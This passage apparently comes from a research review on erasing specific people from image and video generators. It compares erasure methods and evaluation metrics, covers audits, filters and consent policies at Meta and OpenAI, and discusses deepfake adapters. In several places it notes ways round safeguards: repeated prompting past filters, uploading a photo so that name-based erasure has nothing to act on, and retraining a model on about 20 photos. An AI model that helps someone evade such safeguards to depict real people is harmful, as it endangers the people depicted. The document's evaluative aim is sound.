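Dual-stream models should be easier to edit because the text has its own matrices. EraseAnything and another 2025 method, Minimalist Concept Erasure, adapt Flux through its text branch. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Flux in *EraseSAE*, but only for nudity. Their detector found 605 instances of nudity in the unedited model's pictures, 256 after MACE, 199 after EraseAnything, 173 after UCE and 160 after their own method. Older edits can therefore have a large effect on Flux. But success with nudity is weak evidence about erasing people, because a model can avoid nudity by adding clothes, while erasing a person means separating one face from many similar ones.

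### What video adds

An edited video model has to make the target person unrecognisable in every frame, including when she turns her head or walks into better light. Someone who wants to embarrass her needs only one good frame for a screenshot. If each frame had a 5% chance of showing her recognisably and the frames were independent, a 16-frame clip would have a 56% chance of containing at least one such frame (1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56). Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be between 5% and 56%.

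*CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how often an erased style or object appears in at least one frame. It also shows that a concept forms gradually during denoising and occupies different places in different frames, so a fixed edit may miss it or damage the surroundings. The method multiplies three gates, which respond to the picture, the denoising step and the prompt, so it makes almost no change if any gate is close to zero. The main tests cover nudity, styles and objects, so it is unclear how well the gates would distinguish one person from another.

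### Celebrity tests in video

*VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) erased five celebrities, one at a time, from AnimateDiff, which adds a motion module to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The test therefore still depends on an image model from 2022.

VideoEraser needs no training and has two stages. It first masks each word of the prompt in turn to see whether the rest of the prompt then moves away from the target. If so, the word probably refers to the target, and the method removes the target's direction from that word's vector. The second stage changes the noise prediction for every frame:

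ε̃ = ε(z) + w · [(ε(z, p′) − ε(z)) − μ · (ε(z, e) − ε(z))]

Here p′ is the adjusted prompt and e is the target's name. The term multiplied by μ pushes the frame away from the target. VideoEraser calculates μ from an average over all frames, so it pushes each frame equally hard and the face doesn't flicker. It also increases μ during denoising, which leaves the overall composition mostly intact.

The prompts had the form "[name] is [action]", with 100 everyday actions for each target. The GIPHY Celebrity Detector recognised the target in 59.6% of clips before erasure and 5.0% afterwards. Angelina Jolie was the hardest to erase and was still recognised in 16% of clips, while recognition of Donald Trump fell from 33% to zero. Recognition of other celebrities, who should have been unaffected, fell from 63.3% to 48.3%, a relative drop of about a quarter. A negative prompt, which gives the model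 the target's name as something to avoid, reduced recognition of the target less, to 10.8%, and of the others more, to 42.5%.

Xu and colleagues say their measure accounts for targets who appear in only a few frames, but they don't explain exactly how it combines the detector's results. They also ran VideoEraser on CogVideoX, a transformer-based video model, but their scores for that model are for erasing chainsaws and French horns rather than people.

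Wang and colleagues later tested VideoEraser on people in CogVideoX, alongside their own method, EraseSAE. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one thing. EraseSAE gives each target person a separate group of features and keeps those that satisfy a strict comparison. If μ_target is a feature's average response to the target, its score is

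μ_target · max(0, log(μ_target / μ_rival))

where μ_rival is its strongest response to the background or to any of the other people in the training set. A feature that responds more to somebody else scores zero. (The full formula also ignores features that respond to the target only occasionally.) While the model generates a clip, the chosen features show where the target is forming, and EraseSAE steers only those places towards a harmless alternative prompt.

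The targets were Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift, with 200 test prompts each. The table shows how often the GIPHY detector recognised the target and the other celebrities.

| Video model | Method | Target recognised, before → after | Others recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | VideoEraser | 59.6% → 5.0% | 63.3% → 48.3% |
| CogVideoX-5B | VideoEraser | 63.4% → 25.0% | 63.4% → 52.1% |
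| CogVideoX-5B | EraseSAE | 63.4% → 8.0% | 63.4% → 58.6% |
| HunyuanVideo | EraseSAE | 67.1% → 19.2% | 67.1% → 61.5% |

(In the last three rows, the "before" figures for the others are the same as for the targets, because each of the five people takes a turn as the target.)

VideoEraser left five times as many targets recognisable in CogVideoX as in AnimateDiff. The two tests used different people and prompts, and researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, but the gap is still a reason not to assume that results from older models carry over to newer ones. Even EraseSAE left the target recognisable in almost a fifth of HunyuanVideo's clips.

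EraseSAE preserved other people well, but the test made that fairly easy. It included people who look as different as Queen Elizabeth and Elon Musk, and the method chose each person's features by comparing that person with the same four people later used to test preservation. Even so, the other four accounted for about 24% of a typical chosen feature's response. A lookalike from outside the group might activate those features much more strongly.

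Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, present CLEAR, a method that works in the T5 text encoder. It searches for the layer where the target is easiest to separate from related prompts, and subtracts the target's features there. They tested it on Angela Merkel, Joe Biden, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Queen Elizabeth, and measured identity similarity with a face recogniser. In Wan2.2-5B, CLEAR reduced average similarity from 0.50 to 0.02. T2VUnlearning, which fine-tunes the model, also reached 0.02. In the smaller CogVideoX-2B, CLEAR reduced the average from 0.44 to 0.18, and VideoEraser reduced it to 0.11.

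Xie and colleagues' results contradict their claim that CLEAR consistently achieves the lowest similarity for all the celebrities in both models. T2VUnlearning achieved lower similarity for three of the five people in Wan2.2-5B, and VideoEraser had a lower average in CogVideoX-2B. Merkel also adds little to the test, because her similarity in Wan2.2-5B was only about 0.15 before erasure. The celebrity results include no scores for retained people, so they can't support the claim that CLEAR leaves other people intact.

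VideoEraser, EraseSAE and CLEAR, like AdaVD and CARE, leave the model's weights unchanged, so they suit a company's own service better than a published model.

### Recognising someone without the face

People also recognise each other by their walk, gestures, voice, clothes and surroundings. Erasure methods for video tend to preserve these on purpose. Xu and colleagues present VideoEraser's ability to change only the celebrity's face, while keeping the motion and background, as an advantage. Wang and colleagues measure how closely the edited clip matches the structure of the original. On CogVideoX, EraseSAE scores 63 out of 100 and VideoEraser scores 27.

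That is good for a user who wanted the rest of the scene, but it may not be enough for the person who asked to be erased. If a clip shows a politician's familiar hand gestures at her usual lectern, viewers may well know who is meant, even if the face is a stranger's. The GIPHY detector would not recognize the face, so the clip would count as a success. A better test would be to blur the faces in clips from before and after erasure and ask people who know the target to identify her.

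These experiments don't test voice because the models produce silent clips. Some newer generators, such as Google's Veo 3, produce speech as well as video. A developer would also have to erase the person's voice from these models and test that separately with a speaker recogniser, since an edit that changes a face won't necessarily change the voice.

### Videos made from a photo, and commercial models

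All of the celebrity tests above use text prompts that name a famous person. For a private person, a model that animates photos is a bigger threat, and text-based methods offer her little protection. CLEAR changes only how the model processes the prompt, but Wan2.2-5B also accepts a starting picture. A user could presumably upload her photo and type "a woman dancing", which gives CLEAR no name to act on.

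Erasure is also harder to define when a video is made from a photo, because the first frame already contains the face that a model would have to produce itself in ordinary image generation. An edited model would have to change the person's face as soon as the clip began, or refuse to animate it. Methods for photo-based image generators, such as PIU, redirect a face embedding, so they don't carry over directly to a video model that receives the photo's pixels. A developer might do better to check uploaded photos against a list of people who have objected.

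All the video models in these celebrity tests have publicly available weights, which the methods need because they read or change the model's internal activity. Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their commercial video models private, so only those companies could apply such methods to them. An outsider can see that a service refuses to show someone, but can't easily tell whether the company has edited the model, filtered the prompt or applied a rule about likenesses.

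## How can anyone tell that a person has been erased?

If a company says its image generator can no longer draw a particular woman, she could hold it to at least three standards. The model could behave as if it had never been trained on her photos, its pictures could score too low on a face recogniser to count as her, or her friends could look at the pictures and see somebody else. The third standard is probably closest to what most people who ask for erasure want, but researchers have tested it the least.

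### Three standards that disagree

The first standard, from general research on unlearning, is that the edited model should be statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the deleted data. This suits someone who objects to a company using her photos. But a model retrained without those photos may still be able to draw her, so the standard does little for someone who objects to generated pictures of herself.

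In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained a face recogniser on 100,000 people and tested it on 1,000 others. At a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, it matched 91% of the photo pairs that showed the same new person on different occasions. Arc2Face, the photo-based generator, draws people from a recogniser's embeddings, so it should benefit from this ability to recognise people outside the training set.

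The first standard is also hard to check, because a proper comparison requires retraining the model, the expense the company was trying to avoid. Researchers often use membership-inference tests instead, which use a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular photo was in its training data. Öztürk and colleagues cite work showing that tests calibrated on a whole population can miss vulnerable individuals who would be identified by testing each example.

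The recogniser standard has a looser and a stricter version. Öztürk and colleagues call it weak forgetting when the person's scores fall below the threshold but stay higher than those of unrelated people, and strong forgetting when the scores look just like those of unrelated people. For a generator, strong forgetting would mean that its pictures resemble the woman no more than pictures of a stranger do, and a score far below a stranger's would be no better.

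A threshold can also produce a different result from a search for the closest match. Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, tested erasure on 30 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, chosen because other people in the collection had very similar face embeddings. A small add-on redirected each person's embedding towards one of their three nearest neighbours before it reached Arc2Face, whose weights stayed the same. A picture counted as the target person only if she was the closest match in a group of seven people and its similarity to her was at least 0.1465, a threshold that wrongly accepts about 1% of pairs of strangers.

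| Replacement | Its similarity to the target | Pictures matched to the target | Sets of eight pictures with at least one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.87 | 51.9% | 66.7% |
| Random choice of the three | 0.55 | 25.8% | 31.1% |
| Middle neighbour | 0.34 | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| Least similar of the three | 0.29 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The median picture behind the last row had a similarity of 0.23 to the target, well above the threshold, even though the row looks like complete erasure. A system that compared each picture only with her would have accepted at least half of them. They counted as erased because the replacement was an even closer match. Tok acknowledges that someone can avoid being matched in this way. But the replacement's similarity to the target is 0.29, so the same system would probably accept genuine photos of the replacement too. A score above the threshold therefore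 doesn't prove that a picture would fool anyone.

The first row has a different problem. Its similarity of 0.87 is very high for two different people. In PIU's calibration of the same type of recogniser, two photos that scored above 0.6 almost always showed the same person. Tok's figure compares averages of many photos, which raises it somewhat, but some of these "neighbours" may well be the target under a second label. In that case the add-on was redirecting her to her own face, and no method could have passed. Anyone running such a test should check the replacement's photos before trusting the result.

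### What a celebrity classifier misses

The GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which researchers use for most tests of erasure by name, recognises only about 2,300 famous people, so it can't show whether an edit erased a private person. Researchers also tend to leave out celebrities whom the unedited model draws badly, so the scores cover people famous enough for the generator to draw well and the detector to recognise. Even after that selection, the detector failed to recognise the right person in 10.3% of the pictures that unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from names in EMMA, the benchmark by Wei and colleagues.

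Classifiers may become less reliable on edited models. Wei and colleagues labelled pictures of everyday objects by hand and measured how well three classifiers' labels overlapped with theirs, where 1 means identical labels. For the unedited model, the overlap was at least 0.965. For models edited with MACE, UCE and ESD, it averaged 0.68 for the best classifier and 0.37 for the worst. Some of the drop may be due to harder prompts, because only the edited models had to draw objects from descriptions as well as names. Wei and colleagues don't report the same check for the celebrity detector.

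EMMA also tests whether an erased celebrity comes back when the prompt describes them without naming them. ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions of each person, based on their looks, career or cultural influence. Four native English speakers read a sample of these descriptions and picked the right celebrity from five options 93% of the time.

The table shows how often the detector did *not* recognise the target. The first column is for prompts that join the name to another word, such as "confidentTaylorSwift".

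| Model | Name joined to another word | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 24.7% | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 67.3% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| ESD | 99.5% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| UCE | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| MACE | 97.3% | 97.9% | 97.6% |

ESD scores 99.2% on short descriptions, but a model with no erasure scores 96.0%. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is bad at matching descriptions to people, so the test can hardly distinguish a model that can no longer generate a face from one that has lost only the link between the face and a name. Wei and colleagues make the same point about the high celebrity scores. Concept Ablation scores lower than the unedited model, perhaps because it generates images with different software.

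The same test is much more informative for objects, since the unedited model draws the right object from more than 70% of descriptions. MACE removed 98.6% of objects when the prompt named them but only 70.5% when it described them at length. In newer generators that follow descriptions more accurately, erased people could likewise reappear more often when described than when named. A fair test would use only descriptions from which the unedited model draws the right person.

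The joined names are more useful for celebrities, because the unedited model drew the right person from them about 75% of the time. ESD, UCE and MACE still blocked nearly all of those pictures, but this shows only that they work when the name is spelled oddly.

### Testing with the same recogniser and the same photos

A face recogniser can test whether a private person has been erased, because it needs only a few photos of her. But the test can be circular if the same recogniser was used to erase her. PIU chooses the replacement by its ArcFace embedding, and Arc2Face generates faces from ArcFace embeddings. If the edit changed only the features that ArcFace measures, the erasure would pass an ArcFace test even though people still recognised her.

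Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues recognised this risk and scored the pictures again with AdaFace, a separately trained recogniser. The target's similarity was 0.31 with both ArcFace and AdaFace. For retained people it was 0.72 with ArcFace and 0.71 with AdaFace. The scores for the three rival methods also changed by no more than 0.02. Tok did the same check on the nearest-neighbour pictures, and AdaFace matched 49.5% of them to the target, compared with 51.9% for ArcFace. Across all 120 combinations of person and replacement rule, the two recognisers' match rates correlated at 0.94.

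This is good evidence that the results aren't a quirk of ArcFace, but both recognisers could still share a weakness, such as missing a feature that the woman's family would notice immediately.

The way researchers combine the scores can also exaggerate small differences in erasure. PIU's headline measure, SRK, divides the share of retained people's pictures that a recogniser identifies correctly by 0.01 plus the share of the target's pictures that it still identifies as the target. If the first share is 100%, one recognisable target picture in a hundred cuts the score from 100 to 50. Part of the gap between PIU's score of 89 and its rival WID's 49 could therefore come from a handful of pictures. SRK also counts a picture as erased if any other identity is a closer match, however much it still resembles the target.

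A test can also be circular if it uses the same photos as the erasure. With IREU, which edits the photo encoder, Shi and colleagues found a similarity of 0.01 for the photo used in the erasure but 0.15 for other photos of the same person. Öztürk and colleagues, who edit recognisers to stop them matching chosen people, found a larger gap. At the strict threshold, their most thorough method reduced the match rate to zero between photos used in the editing, but it was 10.6% between photos not used. At a looser threshold, which accepts one pair of strangers in a hundred, the rates were 0.2% and 38.0%.

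Another measure is how far, on average, the person's scores would have to shift to match those of unrelated people. This distance was 0.48 before the edit. Afterwards it was 0.006 for the photos used in the edit and 0.11 for other photos of the person. So the method achieved strong forgetting of the photos but only weak forgetting of the person.

A developer who looks only at the original photo may choose the wrong settings. In a *LEGATO* trial on one celebrity, the replacement face moved further and further past the average face.

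| Distance past the average face | Similarity for the photo used | Similarity for other photos |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | 0.35 |
| 10 | −0.08 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 60 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The first two settings are the best when judged by the photo used, but the worst when judged by the celebrity's other photos, which a stranger would find with a search engine.

### What people see

Nguyen and colleagues doubted that any similarity score could show conclusively whether a person had been erased, so they also collected 579 responses from 60 participants about 20 people whom SUGAR and GUIDE had erased and 20 whom they should have retained. Participants looked at a picture of one person and tried to find the same person among five pictures of different people. For retained people, they were right 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. For erased people, between 80% and 100%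 of participants failed to find the match, and the two methods did about equally well.

Somebody guessing among five pictures would be right about 20% of the time, so 1.9% is far too low to be explained by guessing. If the responses were split evenly between the two methods and the two groups of people, about 145 concerned the people GUIDE was meant to leave intact. Guessing would have produced about 29 correct answers, and 1.9% is about three. Either participants could answer "none of these", which the description of the test doesn't mention, or GUIDE had changed the faces so much that they consistently looked more like somebody else in the line-up.

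The results for erased people mean different things depending on whether participants had to choose a picture. If they did, guessing would produce a failure rate of 80% even if nobody recognised the person. If they could decline to choose, as many as a fifth of participants may have seen a real likeness for some erased people.

SUGAR's result for retained people is good in either case. Even if everyone who didn't recognise the face made a guess, more than 80% must have recognised it. GUIDE's result is a good reason to always include retained people in such a test. GUIDE made almost everyone unrecognisable, so the two methods would seem equally good if only the erased people were tested.

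Human judgements of IREU and its rivals give a rough idea of how similarity scores relate to whether people still see the same person. Shi and colleagues tested six conditions. In those where the pictures from before and after erasure had an average similarity of 0.23 or less, 7% to 13% of judgements were "same person". The share rose to 28% at 0.30 and 59% at 0.43.

In SUGAR's test, though, the judges presumably didn't know the people in the pictures, and people are bad at telling whether photos of unfamiliar faces show the same person. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in Photos of the Same Face*, gave British participants 40 photos of two Dutch celebrities and asked them to sort the photos by person. The typical participant made seven or eight piles, and nobody made the correct two. Dutch participants who knew the celebrities mostly sorted the photos correctly.

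Burton, Wilson and colleagues (1999) found a similar gap in *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*. People who knew the targets identified them very well from security footage, while strangers, including police officers experienced in identifying people, did very poorly. Hiding the targets' heads made them much harder for acquaintances to recognise, but hiding their bodies or walk made only a small difference. That is encouraging for methods that change only the face in a video.

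Strangers often mistake two photos of one person for photos of two people, so erasure probably looks more successful to strangers in a test than it would to the erased person's friends. The 86% for SUGAR's retained people doesn't contradict this, because the generator makes both pictures from the same latent code. The pose, lighting and hair should be nearly the same, so participants can match the pictures without recognising the person.

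Familiarity with the target could also help the developer. Nguyen and colleagues designed SUGAR's replacements to keep the target's broad facial features. A stranger might therefore think the person is the same, while a friend might see at once that the face is wrong. Nobody knows which effect is larger, because none of these studies tested erasure on people who knew the target. A simple experiment could show the target's friends new pictures of her generated before the edit, pictures generated after it, and pictures of lookalikes, and ask them who is in each one, with "nobody I know" as a possible answer.

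### What an outside auditor would need

Erased people can often be recovered from edited models, as Tok notes, so even a good result shows only that the person didn't appear in the auditor's tests.

An auditor needs both the edited model and the original. If the original couldn't draw the woman from a given prompt or photo, as with EMMA's descriptions, the edited model's failure to do so isn't evidence that she was erased. The auditor also has to choose the test photos, prompts and random starting noise, and confirm that the company is using the model it submitted, because the company could be dishonest. Öztürk and colleagues cite research showing that a model's provider can pass existing unlearning checks while keeping the information it claims to have removed.

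A method's published scores can't replace testing the company's own model. Tok tried to rebuild PIU from the paper before official code was available and couldn't find a version that both erased the target and left other people intact. Tok acknowledges that the reconstruction may have been at fault, and PIU's code is now public, but a company's engineers could have the same problem.

The auditor should set the threshold before seeing any results, as Tok did, and report how many pictures contain no detectable face. In Tok's early trials, the face detector missed so many faces at a standard setting that the scores mostly reflected those misses. At a more sensitive setting, it found a face in 710 of the 720 pictures for the least similar replacement.

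The number of test pictures also matters. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues generated 25 of each target. If an auditor did the same and recognised the woman in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 11%, because a model with that rate would produce 25 clean pictures in a row about 5% of the time (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need about 300 pictures without a match. A low average across pictures can also be misleading. In Tok's test, replacing people with their middle neighbour left only 2.6% of pictures matching the target, but 6.7% of the sets of eight contained at least one match.

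The audit should also cover retained people, especially those who resemble the target. After Tok's edits, the recogniser correctly matched about 98% of pictures of randomly chosen retained people but only 80% of pictures of the target's nearest neighbours. Without scores from the unedited model, it isn't clear how much of that gap the edits caused, which is another reason to test both models. The auditor should also compare each score with scores for strangers from the same demographic group, because recognisers make more mistakes for some groups than for others.

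The woman's face data may be the hardest thing to get. The auditor needs photos of her that the company never used, preferably from different years and in different lighting. Tok included only people with at least 15 suitable photos and set aside three per person for scoring. A private person would therefore have to give an auditor more pictures of herself than the company may ever have had. To check whether a picture shows her, the auditor would also compute a face embedding, which is likely to fall under the GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data.

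One audit is not enough, because an erasure can weaken when the company updates its model or erases somebody else. The auditor must therefore either keep the erased person's photos or ask for them again. She could limit the risk by keeping the photos on her own computer, running the recogniser there on pictures the auditor sends, and returning only the scores. But a photo-based model still needs at least one photo or embedding of her to generate pictures from her face, so that test would have to run somewhere the company can't keep a copy.

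## When should a person be erased, and would another remedy serve better?

A company that runs its own image generator can usually protect someone without editing the model. It can refuse prompts that name her, check uploaded and generated pictures for her face, or depict only people who have consented. These measures are easier to reverse than erasure, and they don't change how the model draws anyone else. Erasure is more useful when a developer publishes the weights, because people who run a model on their own computers can switch off any filter. But even then it doesn't protect her much, since a user with about 20 photos of her can train the model to draw her again.

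| Remedy | What it stops | Who bears the burden | Personal data it needs | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing photos before training | Pictures requested by name, if few photos remain | The developer | Some photos of her, to find the rest | Lasts until someone trains the model on her photos |
| Blocking names in prompts | Requests that name her | Namesakes, and users with a good reason to ask | Her name | Users can remove it |
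| Blocking faces in uploads and finished pictures | Most pictures of her on that service | Lookalikes | A photo or face embedding | Users can remove it |
| Requiring consent | Pictures of anyone who hasn't agreed | Users, including satirists | The likeness of people who agree | Users can ignore it |
| Taking down fakes | Copies of one picture | The woman herself, every time | The fake, or a fingerprint of it | Works on any website that complies, whichever model made the fake |
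| Erasure | Pictures requested by name or by photo, depending on the method | Lookalikes, and sometimes the replacement | Her name or photos, and more photos for testing | Lasts until someone trains the model on her photos |

### Removing photos before training

A developer may not have to find every photo of a person to stop a model from learning her face. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures an image model must be trained on before it can draw someone by name. They counted the training pictures of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, had three versions of Stable Diffusion generate 1,000 portraits per person, and looked for the count at which the portraits began to resemble the real photos. For faces and art styles together, the threshold was between 200 and 600 pictures, depending on the model.

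This suggests that removing most of a minor celebrity's photos might be enough. But Verma and colleagues compared people with different numbers of photos, and never removed anyone's photos and retrained a model. They estimate that a proper experiment could cost $10 million for a single person with 100,000 photos. Newer models might also need fewer photos to depict someone.

Finding the photos is difficult too. On average, only 60% of the pictures whose captions named a person or style showed that person or style, so the researchers checked each picture against up to ten reference images. A developer would need to do something similar, so a private woman who wants her photos removed would first have to supply some. She would also have to ask before training starts, when she probably hasn't heard of the model. Removing her photos also wouldn't stop generators that work from a supplied photo.

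### What filters catch and what they block by mistake

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes filters at several stages. One program checks the request before generation starts. Another checks uploaded pictures together with the prompt, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the filters with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. For the larger of its two models, forbidden pictures got through 1.09% of the time overall and 0.52% for sexual content.

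The rate was 1.64% in the category that includes compromising fakes of real people, along with religious satire and other things. Even at that rate, someone determined to humiliate an ex-partner can keep trying. If each of 100 prompts had an independent 1.64% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 81%. A service can reduce this risk by suspending the account after repeated attempts, but nobody can do that to a person running a model at home.

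Filters also refuse legitimate requests. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), letting the chatbot refuse requests before they reached the other filters reduced forbidden results on testers' difficult prompts from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the share of permitted requests refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, that share rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

As an opt-out list grows, a face filter becomes more likely to block pictures of people who aren't on it. Suppose a service compares every generated face with everyone on its list, using a recogniser that wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. If the list has n people and errors are independent, the chance of blocking a picture of someone who isn't on it is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. This is about 1% for 100 people, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. A stricter threshold would block fewer strangers but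 miss more pictures of people on the list.

A filter is easier to correct than an edit to the weights. If an actor who asked to be blocked changes his mind, the company can delete his entry from the filter. If it erased him from the model, it has to remove an adapter or restore older weights, and restoring older weights may also bring back people erased after him. A filter can also take context into account. It can allow an obvious cartoon of a prime minister and refuse a realistic picture of her taking a bribe, whereas a model from which she has been erased can't produce either image.

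### Opting out of Muse Image

On 7 July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator built into its Meta AI chatbot. One feature let users tag an Instagram account to put its owner in a generated picture. According to FOX 5 NY's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026), Meta excluded private accounts and users under 18. It included all adults with public accounts by default.

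Meta didn't notify people when someone generated a picture of them. People could opt out by switching off two settings in Instagram's "Sharing and Reuse" menu, but this wouldn't delete pictures that users had already made, according to TechSpot's *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you* (2026).

Critics objected quickly. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) quoted J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, who said people shouldn't discover that their face has become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment". The talent agency CAA wanted clear, documented consent before anyone used a person's likeness. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, told its members to opt out. Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people, but this didn't answer critics who objected to any picture made without permission.

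Meta withdrew the feature on Friday 10 July. It said it had wanted to give people control over their public content but that the feature had "missed the mark", as Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

The case shows what is wrong with opt-outs. A person had to learn that the feature existed, find the right menu and opt out before anybody used her photos. Without notifications, she couldn't tell whether she was too late. Someone without an Instagram account who appeared in a friend's public photos had no setting to change.

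The withdrawal also shows an advantage of controlling a product instead of its weights, since Meta could end the feature in days, presumably without retraining anything. But it may not have stopped every unwanted picture. Muse Image accepts photos as input, so a user could presumably save someone's Instagram photo and upload it. Protection would then depend on Meta's other filters.

### OpenAI's opt-out list and Sora's consent rules

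OpenAI designed its DALL·E models not to produce any pictures of public figures. In March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT, the company began allowing pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI said this would permit educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the choice in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She didn't think the company should rule on who was "important enough" to protect, so it let people decide for themselves. Jang described the list as open to anyone the models could depict, but OpenAI's policy page offered the form to "public figures". A separate written rule covered private people by prohibiting users from editing pictures of any real person without explicit consent.

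It isn't clear how many people used the list. According to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could. The list's current status is also unclear, since the September 2026 system card doesn't mention it.

OpenAI chose a stricter rule for Sora, the video app it launched on 30 September 2025. *Launching Sora responsibly* (OpenAI, 2025) describes "characters", originally called cameos, which let people make their face and voice available for use in videos. Each person decided who could use their character and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included their character, even other users' drafts. OpenAI said it took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not created a character.

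A service that accepts a real face only when it matches a consenting user's account can collect less data about people who object, because it doesn't need a list of everyone who has said no. It also compares each face with one account instead of thousands, which avoids the false matches that a long opt-out list produces.

The rule didn't always work. During the invite-only launch, users generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, the union said OpenAI apologised and promised to strengthen its controls.

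OpenAI also relaxed the rule later. Under *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026), users could animate photos of family and friends after declaring that everyone in them had consented. OpenAI said it applied particularly strict filters to these videos, but it still relied on the uploader's word about consent, and a person who wants to harass someone will presumably lie.

None of these Sora rules protects anyone now. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026 and scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September (*What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). The closure is weak evidence about whether consent rules work, because Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed it to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on other products.

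### Has any company erased a named person?

No company appears to have said publicly that it erased a named person from an image or video model's weights. The OpenAI documents describe filters, refusals and the removal of some personal information from training data. OpenAI also says it used "technical mitigations" to prevent DALL·E from making pictures of public figures. It doesn't specify what these were, so they could include changes to the weights.

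A company could have erased someone from its model's weights without announcing it. But a company with a private model might have good reasons not to bother. Opt-out requests arrive one at a time, and a filter can handle each one immediately. Editing the weights means testing the model again, and the company would probably keep the filter anyway in case the edit failed.

### Fakes and add-ons that people have already made

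Takedown is the only remedy that doesn't depend on the model's developer. But it removes fake pictures one at a time, and other people have often seen a fake before the woman in it finds it.

Websites can also remove the models that make the fakes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models built to depict identifiable people, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) separately counted 33,804 such add-ons on Civitai, about 15% of the add-ons in its dataset. Most are LoRA adapters like MACE's, but trained to add a person instead of removing one.

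Hawkins and colleagues examined a sample of about 2,000 adapters more closely and found that 96% depicted women, with no suggestion that the women had consented. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. A person can make such an adapter in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 photos and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

These figures are the strongest argument against relying on erasure in published models. Even if a developer erases an actress perfectly before releasing the weights, a user can train an adapter on her photos the same afternoon, and adapters made for an earlier version of the model may still work. If the developer has already released the unedited model, users can keep using it. Erasure has some value because it blocks casual requests by name and makes determined users do some extra work, but it doesn't help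 a woman whose stalker already has enough photos of her to train an adapter.

Removing adapters from websites has limits too. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people and all pictures of them, even harmless ones (*Policy Update*, 2025). The ban made the models harder to find, but users had organised to save them, and 404 Media found about 5,000 on Hugging Face, another model-sharing site.

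### Privacy and dignity against satire and history

The people who want stronger controls don't all want them for the same reason, and their reasons support different remedies.

Protection from sexual fakes is the most urgent reason to erase someone, but it mainly supports a rule against sexual pictures of any real person, which protects even people who have never heard of an opt-out list. That rule isn't enough, though. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI companies face allegations of prioritising profits over effective rightsholder-oriented guardrails* describes a woman who received AI-generated pictures of herself hanging from a noose and screaming while on fire, both of which would have passed a filter that looks only for nudity.

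The argument from dignity goes further. CAA holds that nobody should use a person's name or likeness without consent, whatever the picture shows. This rule is appealing for private people, but taken literally it would let a president forbid cartoons of himself.

Public Citizen also worries about elections. In November 2025 it asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2, and Branch told Fortune (2025) that the group's biggest concern was the potential threat to democracy. Requiring consent wouldn't address that concern, because a politician might agree to a fake video of himself rescuing a child from a flood. The video could still mislead voters, and labels or rules against deception would help them more than erasure.

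Jang, by contrast, argues that companies overestimate the harm from new tools and undervalue ordinary benefits such as humour, which she thinks shouldn't have to be justified against worst cases. She adds that nobody sees the useful work that a ban prevents. This is a fair warning against blocking everything, but most of the benefit goes to users and most of the harm to the people in the pictures, so weighing total benefit against total harm can hide an unfair result.

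Erasure is a poor compromise between these positions because it blocks good jokes as well as cruel fakes. If only a few generators erase someone, people can still satirize them by drawing or using another tool. But if every major generator erased the same politician, people who can't draw would lose a useful way to mock him.

### Private people, politicians, performers, children and the dead

Private people have the strongest claim not to appear in generated pictures, but erasing their names would achieve almost nothing because most models can't draw them by name. They need a service that checks whether the people in uploaded photos have consented, and a quick takedown process for pictures that get through. If the developer of a generator that works from photos publishes its weights, erasure could add a second layer of protection.

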